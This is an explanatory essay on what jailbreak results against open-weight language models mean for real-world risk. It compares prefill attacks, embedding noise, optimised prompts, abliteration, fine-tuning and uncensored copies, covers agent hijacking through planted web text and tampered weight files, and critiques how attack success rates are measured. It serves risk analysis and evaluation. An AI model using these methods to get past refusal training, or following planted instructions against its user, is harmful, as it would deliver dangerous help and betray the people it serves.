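# What jailbreak results on open-weight models tell us about risk

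## What is a jailbreak on an open-weight model?

A jailbreak is an input or setting that makes an AI model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Most published jailbreaks concern large language models, programs that write text one fragment at a time. Many target open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Researchers usually report a jailbreak with an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge counts the attack as successful. How much this rate matters outside the laboratory depends on who the attacker is, what they already control and what the attack adds.

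### Weights and who holds them

A model's weights are stored in a file that can be fairly small. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also open-weight, runs with as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Self-hosting means running a model like these on hardware the user owns or rents, rather than through the developer's service.

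The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through an interface, such as a chat app or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests and get answers). *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) counts OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 as closed, and Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 as open-weight.

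The line between open-weight and closed models is a bit blurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, including one that lets customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, that is, train it further on their own examples. These customers change the weights without seeing them. "Open-weight" also implies less openness than "open source", since most developers who publish weights don't release their training code and data.

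Publishing weights is irreversible because existing copies keep working whatever the developer does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

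### Refusals, templates and prefill

A language model is first trained to continue text. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, typically with sample answers and with rewards for answers that human raters prefer. This second stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Much of what the model learned earlier remains because, as Casper and colleagues note, knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A jailbreak gets the model to give answers that it is able to give but would normally refuse.

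A chat model produces its side of a conversation by continuing text in the same way. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, explains that the model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). The chat template is the fixed format that marks which text comes from the system (the standing instructions of whoever deployed the model), the user and the model. The guide gives an example of two chat models that use different markers even though they were built on the same base model, and warns that the wrong markers make such models perform drastically worse.

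Developers also train models to give some roles more weight than others. In the gpt-oss format, system instructions outrank those of the application's developer, which outrank the user's, and text returned by tools comes last. Models learn a tendency to follow this ranking, but no separate channel enforces it. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many attacks on language-model applications to this lack of separation. Instructions and data arrive mixed together, so someone who can supply data can try to insert instructions.

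Prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's answer. It has many innocent uses. For example, a programmer who wants structured data can write the first few characters of the record and let the model complete it. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, includes an example where the question is about Claude's favourite colour and the prefill begins the answer, leaving Claude to explain why it picked green.

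*J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against prefill attacks, describes how they work. At every position, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Suppose the answer begins at position p. Normally the model generates every token from p onward. With a prefill of k tokens, someone else fixes positions p to p + k − 1, and the model generates its first token at p + k. The probabilities for that token are the same as if the model had generated the fixed tokens itself. In a prefill attack, the fixed tokens are the beginning of a compliant answer, so the model starts generating after the point where a refusal would normally begin.

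An attacker therefore needs to control the start of the answer. Anyone who self-hosts the model can do this. On a served model, the provider decides whether to allow it, and that policy can change. Anthropic used to advertise prefill as a feature, but Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes agent software. A prefill result on a downloaded model may have no counterpart on a service that rejects prefilled answers.

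### Safeguards in the model and around it

Refusal training is a model-level safeguard, meaning that it is trained into the weights and comes with every copy of the model. A system-level safeguard is one that whoever serves the model runs around it, such as input and output filters, misuse monitoring, or account bans. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems. It warned that some of them would have to add safeguards to match those on its own API.

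A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, though they call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Zingg and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can enforce output filtering on a local copy. A self-hoster can also attack the model-level safeguard by tampering, which means changing the weights or internal activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it runs). Tampering methods include fine-tuning and abliteration, which suppresses refusals by editing the model directly, without further training.

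When a researcher downloads a model and jailbreaks it on a laboratory machine, the experiment normally tests only the model-level safeguard. This is the only safeguard a self-hoster faces, but a customer of a served model also faces other defences that the experiment doesn't test.

### Three kinds of access

Security researchers use a threat model to specify who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what stands in their way. They usually describe access as "white-box" (the attacker has the model's internals) or "black-box" (the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs). But "white-box" covers activities that require different kinds of access. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) uses the term for computing gradients, which show how small changes would alter the model's output, changing the weights, and manipulating activations while the model runs. An attacker can compute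 gradients on any copy of the model, but changing the weights or activations matters to a victim or a provider only if the attacker can reach the copy that is in use.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, draws the boundary elsewhere. Its white-box attacker has full access to the weights, gradients and architecture, but cannot fine-tune the model or use prefill. Anyone with the weights on their own machine can do both, but the restriction makes sense if the attacker studies one copy of the model and attacks another, such as one that a company serves to the public.

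A jailbreak test on an open-weight model does not always give the attacker access to the weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tests seven models, including downloadable versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, but gives its attacker only a text API. Some people do use open-weight models this way, through hosting companies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) limits the attacker further, to a single prompt and a single response. Neither choice is a mistake, but the two sets of results apply to different kinds of attacker.

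It helps to split access into three.

An attacker who has a copy of a model can inspect its weights, compute gradients and try thousands of inputs with nobody watching. The attacker can also use that copy to prepare attacks on a different model, in which case the copy is called a surrogate. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on.

Controlling the running instance of a model means deciding which weights it loads, how the chat template is filled in, whether the response is prefilled, and whether a filter checks the output.

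An attacker's control over the text that reaches the model can range from writing the whole conversation to placing one sentence on a web page that the model might read.

NIST's taxonomy already contains most of this split. It separates what an attacker knows about a model from what the attacker can do, and it treats sending queries, altering outside material that the model will read, and modifying the model itself as distinct capabilities. In practice, knowledge and control don't always go together. A customer of a company that serves an open-weight model can study an identical copy but controls only the messages sent to the served one. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model has some control over the instance but no copy to study.

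### Four attackers

The person misusing a self-hosted model has all three kinds of access. With no provider in between, the only remaining safeguard is the refusal training in the weights, which this person is free to attack or remove. Later improvements by the developer won't help much. Zingg and colleagues point out that a security hole in ordinary software usually hurts whoever runs the program, who therefore wants it fixed. With a jailbroken model, the person running it is the attacker, who has no reason to install a safer version, and the victims may never have used the model.

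A user of someone else's API controls their own messages and whatever settings the provider exposes. According to NIST, some services let users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities behind each word. If the model is open-weight, the user can also practise on their own copy. The provider's filters, monitoring and bans still apply to the API, and Casper and colleagues also list identity checks on customers.

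An agent is a model that a program lets take actions such as browsing, sending email or running code. Agent hijacking means making an agent serve an outsider, who never talks to it directly but plants text that it reads while working for its user. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives stealing the user's data and running malicious code as typical aims. Zingg and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a seller hides instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive product. They group this with jailbreaks under "inference-time adversary" because both work through the model's inputs. That grouping is too coarse for judging risk, because the user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim in a hijacking. Refusal training may not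 apply, since buying a more expensive product isn't a harmful request. The hijacking instead depends on the model failing to rank its user's instructions above text it happens to read.

Someone who distributes altered copies of a model acts before the user runs it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who can rewrite the weight file, perhaps as a malicious maintainer or through a hijacked publishing account, but who cannot see the victim's queries, the outputs or anything inside the model once it runs. A careful downloader can catch the swap by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with that of the original, though Zingg and colleagues doubt that everyone does. Other distributors say openly that they have altered the model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models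 specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who downloads one of these to misuse it is a self-hosting attacker using a model that someone else has already tampered with.

| Attacker | Copy to study | Control of the running instance | Control of text | Safeguards in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person misusing a self-hosted model | Yes | Full | All of it | Refusal training, which the attacker can remove |
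| User of someone else's API | Yes if the model is open-weight, otherwise at most a surrogate | Only the settings the provider offers | Their own messages | Refusal training; the provider's filters, monitoring and bans |
| Outsider who plants text for an agent | Same as for the API user | None | A page, email or file the agent may read | The model's training to rank instructions; filters, limits on the agent's actions, and human approval, if the operator has set them up |
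| Distributor of altered copies | Yes | Sets the weights in advance, then none | None | Hash checks by the downloader; removal by the hosting platform; limits on what the receiving system lets the model do |

### The same jailbreak in four hands

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. A researcher downloads the model, finds an input that makes it name the murderer nine times in ten, and publishes a 90% attack success rate.

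A reader who runs the model at home can use the input and will probably get the name. The jailbreak saves this reader a little trouble, since they could also have got the name by writing the start of the model's answer themselves (a prefill), modifying the weights, or reading the book's last chapter.

Now suppose a book club serves the model to its members, with a filter that blocks any answer containing the name and a log of who asked. The researcher's input still defeats the refusal, but the filter stops the answer. A member who wants the name has to get past both the refusal and the filter before the club notices and closes the account. The 90% was measured on the model alone, so the share of members who would succeed could be far lower.

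A prankster who has read the book hides a line on a review site so that members' reading assistants name the murderer when they summarise reviews. In this case, the name reaches people who did not want it. The researcher typed the input as the user and did not test whether similar words would work from inside a web page.

A second prankster uploads an altered copy under the original's name, and this copy reveals the murderer in every book recommendation. No jailbreak is involved. The damage depends on how many people download the file without checking it, not on the researcher's 90%.

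The murderer's name is also printed in every copy of the novel, so even the reader at home, for whom the attack works best, could have learned it by borrowing the book. Bengio and colleagues discuss this comparison as marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what the same people could already do. They warn that it is difficult to estimate, and that small increases from one release after another can add up to a large one. Published jailbreaks involve requests more serious than a spoiler, but for each one we still have to ask what must be true for a bypassed refusal to add harm.

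## What does someone who already holds the weights gain from a jailbreak?

The reader at home in the detective-novel example could use the researcher's jailbreak but hardly needed it. The same reasoning gives a general argument that jailbreaks of open-weight models are moot for anyone who runs the model themselves. It has three premises:

1. A self-hoster controls the running instance, so only the refusal training in the weights stands in the way.
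2. Tampering removes refusals cheaply.
3. Other people have already removed them and posted the altered copies.

If all three hold, a jailbreak prompt seems to give someone who runs the model locally nothing new. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a Substack essay, makes much the same points: nobody monitors a local model, skilled users can often remove its refusals with moderate effort, and everyone else can download a copy with the refusals already removed.

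However, the premises don't fully support the conclusion. A prompt adds nothing only if the same people can use the other routes with no more money or effort and get answers that are at least as good.

### Does the attacker control the instance?

The first premise is true almost by definition for a self-hoster. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed, adds that access rules are as ineffective here as filters, because anyone can download the weights.

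It is less clear how many people self-host. A laptop can run gpt-oss-20b, but the largest open-weight models are far bigger. The Chinese developer Moonshot puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That is about 25 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. The chipmaker AMD describes running Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, on a server with eight accelerators, each with 288 gibibytes of memory.

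Anyone can rent such a server, and then the premise holds for them too. Someone who doesn't rent one has to use a copy that a company hosts, and has only an API user's control over it.

### How cheaply can tampering remove refusals?

As early as 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for regulating access to AI, cites that result and one by Yang and colleagues, who needed only about a hundred training examples. A few steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo refusal training, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post estimates that undoing even the most resistant safeguard it covers, on a model of about 7 billion weights, would cost around $200.

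*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that abliteration takes a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor, and tests whether newer models resist it better than older ones. The study paired an earlier and a later release from each of several developers, with models of 4 to 32 billion weights, and gave every model the same nominal budget of 100 search trials. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. With the established methods, the newer model's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than that of the older model in its pair. With a recent alternative, it was between 26 points lower and 34 points higher.

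So a standard edit can leave a good deal of refusal in place, and it leaves more on some newer models than it did on older ones. That hinders someone who runs the tool once and gives up. It is weaker evidence about a patient attacker, because Young measured how much refusal remained after a fixed budget, not how much work full removal would take. The second premise holds for that attacker, at least for models of the sizes people have tested.

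### Do altered copies already circulate?

People have removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight models. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions, mostly so that they would run on ordinary hardware. An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Neither count measures how many people use such models, because one person can download many files or run a single copy that many people use. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check its labels against human ones.

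Until November 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals took a working knowledge of its internals. Then a free tool reduced the job to one command, and the number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Taking the copies down is hard because so many accounts hold them. One account that had published 936 repackaged models no longer has a profile on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere.

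Still, an altered copy can't always fully replace the model someone wants to misuse. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the entries 10a Labs found, so altered copies are most common among small models, which are generally less capable. Altered copies don't always comply, either. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models answered 74.1% of unsafe requests, a lower rate than those reported for many published jailbreaks.

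### What recent attack papers assume

Some papers on new jailbreaks are clearer than others about who would use the attack. Three recent papers report very high success rates on open-weight models. For each, we can ask whether someone with the access the attack requires had an easier way to get the same result.

The largest study of prefill attacks is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI. The researchers assume that the attacker runs the model locally, but add that several providers' APIs also allow prefill. They tried 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each, on models from six developers. The main test set has 179 harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a success only if two automatic judges both rated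 the answer as strongly helpful.

On five of the six large recent models the researchers highlight, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on at least 74% of requests, and on four of those five it succeeded on more than 90%. With all 23 kinds available, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. The sixth model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, was more resistant, but its rate with all 23 kinds was still 75%. Even without a prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests when the researchers asked each one 115 times.

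Someone running these models locally could instead download an altered copy. Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated copies of three of the models. Asked directly with no prefill, the copies answered 78%, 92% and 98% of the requests, roughly as many as the original models answered with the full set of prefills. The researchers themselves used a ready-made abliterated model to write most of their prefills, explaining that this spares an attacker the trouble of altering one.

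But the answers differed in quality. The researchers had another model compare the best answer from each route for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the abliterated copy's answers higher in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen3-Next models, and the prefilled answers higher in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison was preliminary and may have favoured prefill, because the best prefilled answer was chosen from up to 115 per request, against five for the abliterated copies. Even so, it is some evidence that a self-hoster could occasionally get better answers from a prefill than from an altered copy.

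**Optimised prompts.** *TASO* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) automates the search for a prompt that works on a given request. In its full threat model, the attacker knows all the weights of an open-weight model and can compute gradients, but can only query a closed model and see the probabilities of its most likely next tokens. The threat model doesn't cover whether an attacker who has the weights could also change them.

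On 50 requests from a standard test set, the attack succeeded on 82% to 98%, depending on the open-weight model. It took between about 5 and 76 minutes per request on Nvidia H100 processors. Llama-3-70B was the slowest, and at its average pace all 50 requests would take more than 60 hours. Someone who holds the weights could use less computing time by removing the model's refusals once and then asking as many questions as they liked.

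A jailbreak makes more sense against a closed model, whose weights the attacker can't edit. Wang and colleagues report an 80% success rate on GPT-4-Turbo, using about 205 queries per request. The argument that jailbreaks are moot for someone who holds the weights doesn't apply to that result, but the success rates of 82% to 98% on open-weight models don't measure how well the attack works on a closed model.

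**Embedding noise.** The third attack adds random noise to the numbers a model converts a prompt into. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack worked on all 100 test requests for all six models tested, typically in under a minute per request on one processor. The models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights.

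The paper has no threat-model section. It correctly presents the attack as needing no knowledge of the weights, but the attacker has to access the internals of the running program, which an ordinary text API doesn't allow. The paper acknowledges near the end that the technique works only on open-weight models, so anyone who can use it can also tamper with the model.

The paper compares the attack with two methods that disable refusals inside the model. Those methods succeeded on 91% and 94% of requests on average. The paper stresses that they take longer than the attack to produce a first jailbreak. But most of that time is preparation, and afterwards they run about as fast per request as the attack does. The comparison leaves out the option of downloading a copy of the model that someone else has already altered.

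The 100% figure also includes two models that rarely refused direct requests. Asked directly, with 20 tries per request, they gave an unsafe answer to 97% and 99% of the requests. For some requests, only the noise attack got an unsafe answer. Dubey and colleagues' examples range from a treatment plan for someone with AIDS to instructions for a school shooting. A self-hoster who relied on the other methods in the comparison would not have got those answers. But on Llama-3.1-8B, which refused far more when asked directly, the best of the other methods still worked on 92% of requests.

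*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which attacks and then rebuilds a jailbreak defence, assumes an attacker who can see every weight, activation and gradient but may not modify the weights. That restriction is reasonable for testing a defence but unrealistic for someone running the model on their own computer. *Activation Surgery* (2026) assumes an attacker closer to that person, with full control of the machine but little expertise, data or computing power. Its method also leaves the weights unchanged, although nothing would stop such an attacker from changing them.

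*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that bad actors already have weaker open-weight models without guardrails, and examines what they can gain by combining these with a stronger closed model. Under that threat model, a new jailbreak for the weaker model would give them no new capability.

### The routes compared

The table compares these attacks with the other ways of getting an answer that a model would normally refuse. The success rates come from different models and test sets, so they give only a rough ranking.

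| Route | What the person must control | Skill | Cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a prompt that someone shared | Their own messages | None | Seconds | Varies by prompt and model; can fail on a new version |
| Using a hosted service that offers an altered model | Their own messages | None | $0.20 per million input tokens on one service | About 2% refusals reported for one such model (10a Labs) |
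| Running an altered copy | The running instance | Installing software | A download and suitable hardware | 78% to 98% on three models (Struppek and colleagues) |
| Prefill | The start of the answer | A little code | Little beyond running the model | 74% to over 90% with the best kind on most large recent models (Struppek and colleagues) |
| Embedding noise | The inside of the running program | Some code | Typically under a minute per request | 100% on six small models (Dubey and colleagues) |
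| Optimised prompt | A copy to compute gradients on | Running research code | About 5 to 76 minutes per request | 82% to 98% (Wang and colleagues) |
| Abliteration | The weights | One command since late 2025 | One processor, once per model | Leaves some refusals, depending on model and method (Young) |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Training a model | Under $200 for a 70-billion-weight model in 2023, once | Undid the safety training |

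Of the methods that require control of the instance or the weights, using an altered copy of the model takes the least skill and no extra work for each request, though the copy still refuses some requests. A jailbreak prompt is the better option only for people who control nothing but their own messages.

### Who might still need the prompt?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports the mootness argument. It says that the safeguards of open-weight models are much easier to remove than those of closed ones, and that malicious actors can undo the safety training or fine-tune a model for harmful uses. But it expects that many users won't have the skill or incentive to do this, and identifies highly motivated actors as the concern. Similarly, it considers takedowns a significant barrier to many casual misusers but not to someone determined to find a copy. *The 2026 Singapore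 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls the safeguards relatively easy to remove, and says developers should test for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining.

The point about skill has weakened since late 2025, when removal came to take only one command. A casual misuser doesn't need to run even that, because others already host uncensored models. 10a Labs found 110 software projects that mention the messaging app Telegram, with uncensored models running as chat bots for people with no technical background. It also describes a company that sells access to uncensored models through an API. The *tamper resistance* post adds that AI agents increasingly do the engineering for people who couldn't do it themselves.

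Hardware is a harder obstacle to overcome. Someone who wants the most capable open-weight model without its refusals may find no altered copy that they can run and no service that hosts one. If a company hosts the original, a jailbreak prompt may be their only way around the refusals, and it must also get past any filters the company uses.

Prompts are also quick to use and share. A paragraph of text is easier to send than a 60-gigabyte file, and using it requires no special software. These advantages apply only to static prompts, which work unchanged on many requests. The search by Wang and colleagues must be rerun for each request, so sharing one of its prompts helps only people with the same question. Struppek and colleagues add that prompt jailbreaks can be brittle and may need adapting when a new version of a model appears. A self-hoster can keep the old version, but a hosting company's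 customer has to use whichever version the company runs.

Someone who holds the weights might also get better answers by using a good prompt on the unaltered model, because tampering can damage a model. Some evidence supports this. Young found that the measure abliteration tools use to limit side effects did not reliably prevent a loss of capability. Young also cites an experiment in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

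Jailbreak prompts can also damage a model's abilities, possibly more than changing its weights does. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a study of fine-tuning attacks, reports that prompts which make a model more willing typically make its answers much worse, and that prompts which preserve its abilities are uncommon. Fine-tuning may preserve them better. The effects of prefill vary. On gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose prefills that worked on harmful requests lowered its score by between 10 and 54 percentage points on a mathematics test where it normally scores 96%, while a prefill tailored to the model lowered it by about 5. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing with most prefills. The damage therefore depends on the model and method, and prompts don't generally do less of it than changing the weights.

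### An invented population of misusers

A made-up example shows how much these replies matter. Suppose 1,105 people want to misuse an open-weight model. Of these, 1,000 can only type prompts into a hosted copy, 100 can download and run an altered copy, and 5 can fine-tune the model themselves. A jailbreak prompt that works 98% of the time is going around. The developer then releases a version on which the prompt works only 10% of the time, and every hosting company switches to that version. Assume the other two routes always work.

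| What they can do | People | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type prompts | 1,000 | 980 | 100 |
| Run an altered copy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tune | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,105 | 1,085 | 205 |

The better refusal training stops 880 people and has no effect on the other 105. Whether that is a large improvement depends on what people can do with the answers.

Suppose first that the person holding the weights wants abusive messages to send to a stranger. Anyone can send a message, so each successful attempt could cause harm, and fixing the jailbreak cuts the total by 81%. The jailbreak prompt therefore made a real difference for this kind of misuse.

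Now suppose that they want help with a weapon that takes laboratory skill to make, and that 1 of the 1,000, 10 of the 100 and 4 of the 5 have this skill. The number of people with both the answer and the skill to use it falls from about 15 before the change to about 14 after it. The attack success rate drops by 88 points in both cases, but here the danger hardly changes. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that safety tests account for this difference by weighting the severity of a jailbreak by how likely someone is to carry out the harm and how hard that would be. The difference matters for interpreting the prefill study because its main test set concentrates on weapons that take laboratory skill to make.

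Both results depend on people staying in their groups. If half of the 880 people the new version stops move to an uncensored chat service, those 440 succeed after all, and the total falls only to 645. People who want abusive messages seem quite likely to switch, since a small model without refusals can write them as well as a large one.

The second result also depends on a correlation between skill with models and skill in the laboratory, which may not exist. If 50 of the 1,000 were trained chemists who had never installed a model, the new version would cut the number of capable misusers from about 63 to about 19. But a chemist prepared to spend months making a weapon would probably also take the time to install an altered copy.

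## What does a high attack success rate measure?

We can't directly compare the success rates Struppek and colleagues reported for prefill with those Dubey and colleagues reported for embedding noise, because the two teams used different models, requests and judges. Changing any of these, or the number of tries, can move an attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

### How researchers produce the rate

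Researchers pick a set of harmful requests, apply the attack to each one, collect one or more answers from the model, and have a judge decide which answers count as successes. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version of the calculation. For n requests and up to K answers per request:

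attack success rate = (requests with at least one answer that the judge accepts) / n

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of K answers is acceptable. If an attack gets 1 acceptable answer and 99 refusals on every request, its success rate with K = 100 is 100%.

An attack's success rate depends partly on the requests used to test it. A language model wrote the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, and 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) criticises this repetition. It also points to another test set that asks about marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 discusses readily. Including requests that the model never refuses raises the success rate of any attack.

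Souly and colleagues put together 313 requests that the major developers' models refused. They also required that someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that answers would be easy to grade and harmless to publish. This is sensible for a test of refusals, but we learn almost nothing about marginal risk from a perfect score, because the attacker has saved only about an hour of research.

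A team that tries several attacks can report the best attack's result for each model, or count a request as a success if any attack worked on it. The second method gives higher figures. When Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, the best single one averaged 0.74 out of 1, but choosing the best one for each request raised the average to 0.95. The higher figure applies to an attacker who will try all 37 and can tell which answer is best.

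### Strength and success

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, use two measures that keep reliable attacks apart from lucky ones. They sample m answers to the same attacked prompt, and a judge gives each answer a score s between 0 (safe or irrelevant) and 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). Then:

jailbreak strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

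jailbreak success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₘ

They set m to 10 and use a threshold of 0.5 to decide whether an attack worked.

Suppose an attack produces ten answers, of which nine score 0 and one scores 0.9. Its strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9, so it counts as having worked. Suppose a different attack produces ten answers that each score 0.4. Its strength is 0.4, more than four times as high, but its success is also only 0.4, so it counts as a failure.

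The choice between the maximum and the mean depends on whether the attacker can recognise the good answer. Suppose one answer in ten is good. If the other nine are refusals, anyone can discard them, so the maximum is the right figure. If the other nine are confident nonsense, the attacker needs to know the subject well enough to spot the good one. An attacker who doesn't is more or less picking at random, so the mean better describes their prospects.

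Access matters as well, since a customer of a monitored service takes a risk with every attempt and a self-hoster does not.

### What repeated tries do to the rate

If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.02, the chance that at least one of K = 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. For the same attack on the same model, a researcher who tries each request once would report a success rate of about 2%, and one who tries each request 50 times and counts any success would report about 64%.

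The formula assumes that all requests are equally hard, which is rarely true. If the chance of success per try is 4% on half of the requests and zero on the other half, the average is still 2%, but the rate after 50 tries is only about 44% and can never exceed 50%. Researchers therefore have to measure how fast the rate climbs, because they can't calculate it from a single-try result.

Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers without using any attack. They sent 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, and collected 100 answers to each, using the default randomness setting in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one answer per request, the model complied with none of the requests. With 100, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of them, while a researcher who read the answers informally estimated about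 42%.

If researchers compare an attack that gets many tries with a single direct request, part of the apparent effect comes from asking repeatedly. Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving direct requests as many tries as the prefill attacks.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna-7B, another small open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues first compared a rewriting attack that could use up to 25 answers per request with a fiction-based attack that had one. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both were limited to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fiction-based attack's rose to 66%. The second comparison also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

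### What the judge accepts

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and used three automatic judges to assess the answers. The table also includes the test with 100 repeated requests.

| Judge | What counts as a success | Average over eight attacks | Translation attack | 100 direct requests, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | An answer with none of the listed refusal phrases | 68% | 96% | 100% |
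| Fine-tuned classifier | An answer with a risk score above 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | An answer that is not a refusal and is specific and convincing enough | 27% | 3% | 50% |

The translation attack, which puts the request into a less widely spoken language, ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these answers as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

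We can't correct for this by assuming that one judge is always stricter. The fiction-based attack had a success rate of 0% according to the classifier and 37% according to the Qwen3 judge. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this experiment either, so we can't treat its figures as the true rates.

A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of worthless answers. With one answer per request, this adds about a percentage point to the success rate. With 100 answers per request, if the errors are independent, about 63% of requests would count as successes even if every answer was worthless.

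### Refusal, detail and correctness

Suppose a model must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel, and a user sends it a jailbreak prompt. If the model replies with three paragraphs about the author's childhood, it has not refused, but it has not revealed the murderer either. If it names the gardener and gives a motive and a chapter number, the answer is detailed, but the user has learned who the murderer is only if the gardener did it.

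Keyword matching checks only for refusal. Souly and colleagues designed their StrongREJECT judge to consider detail too, after trying to reproduce a paper that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a translation attack. They found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. StrongREJECT gives an answer the score

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and these ratings are then rescaled to 0–1. An answer that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 0.5.

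The researchers compared the scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by only 0.01. HarmBench, a judge that another team released at about the same time, did almost as well.

However, a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Judges may miss few such errors on questions that anyone could research in an hour, but they could miss many on laboratory work, because a fluent answer can convince a judge that lacks the expertise to find the mistake. Human raters without that expertise would have the same trouble.

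### The jailbreak tax

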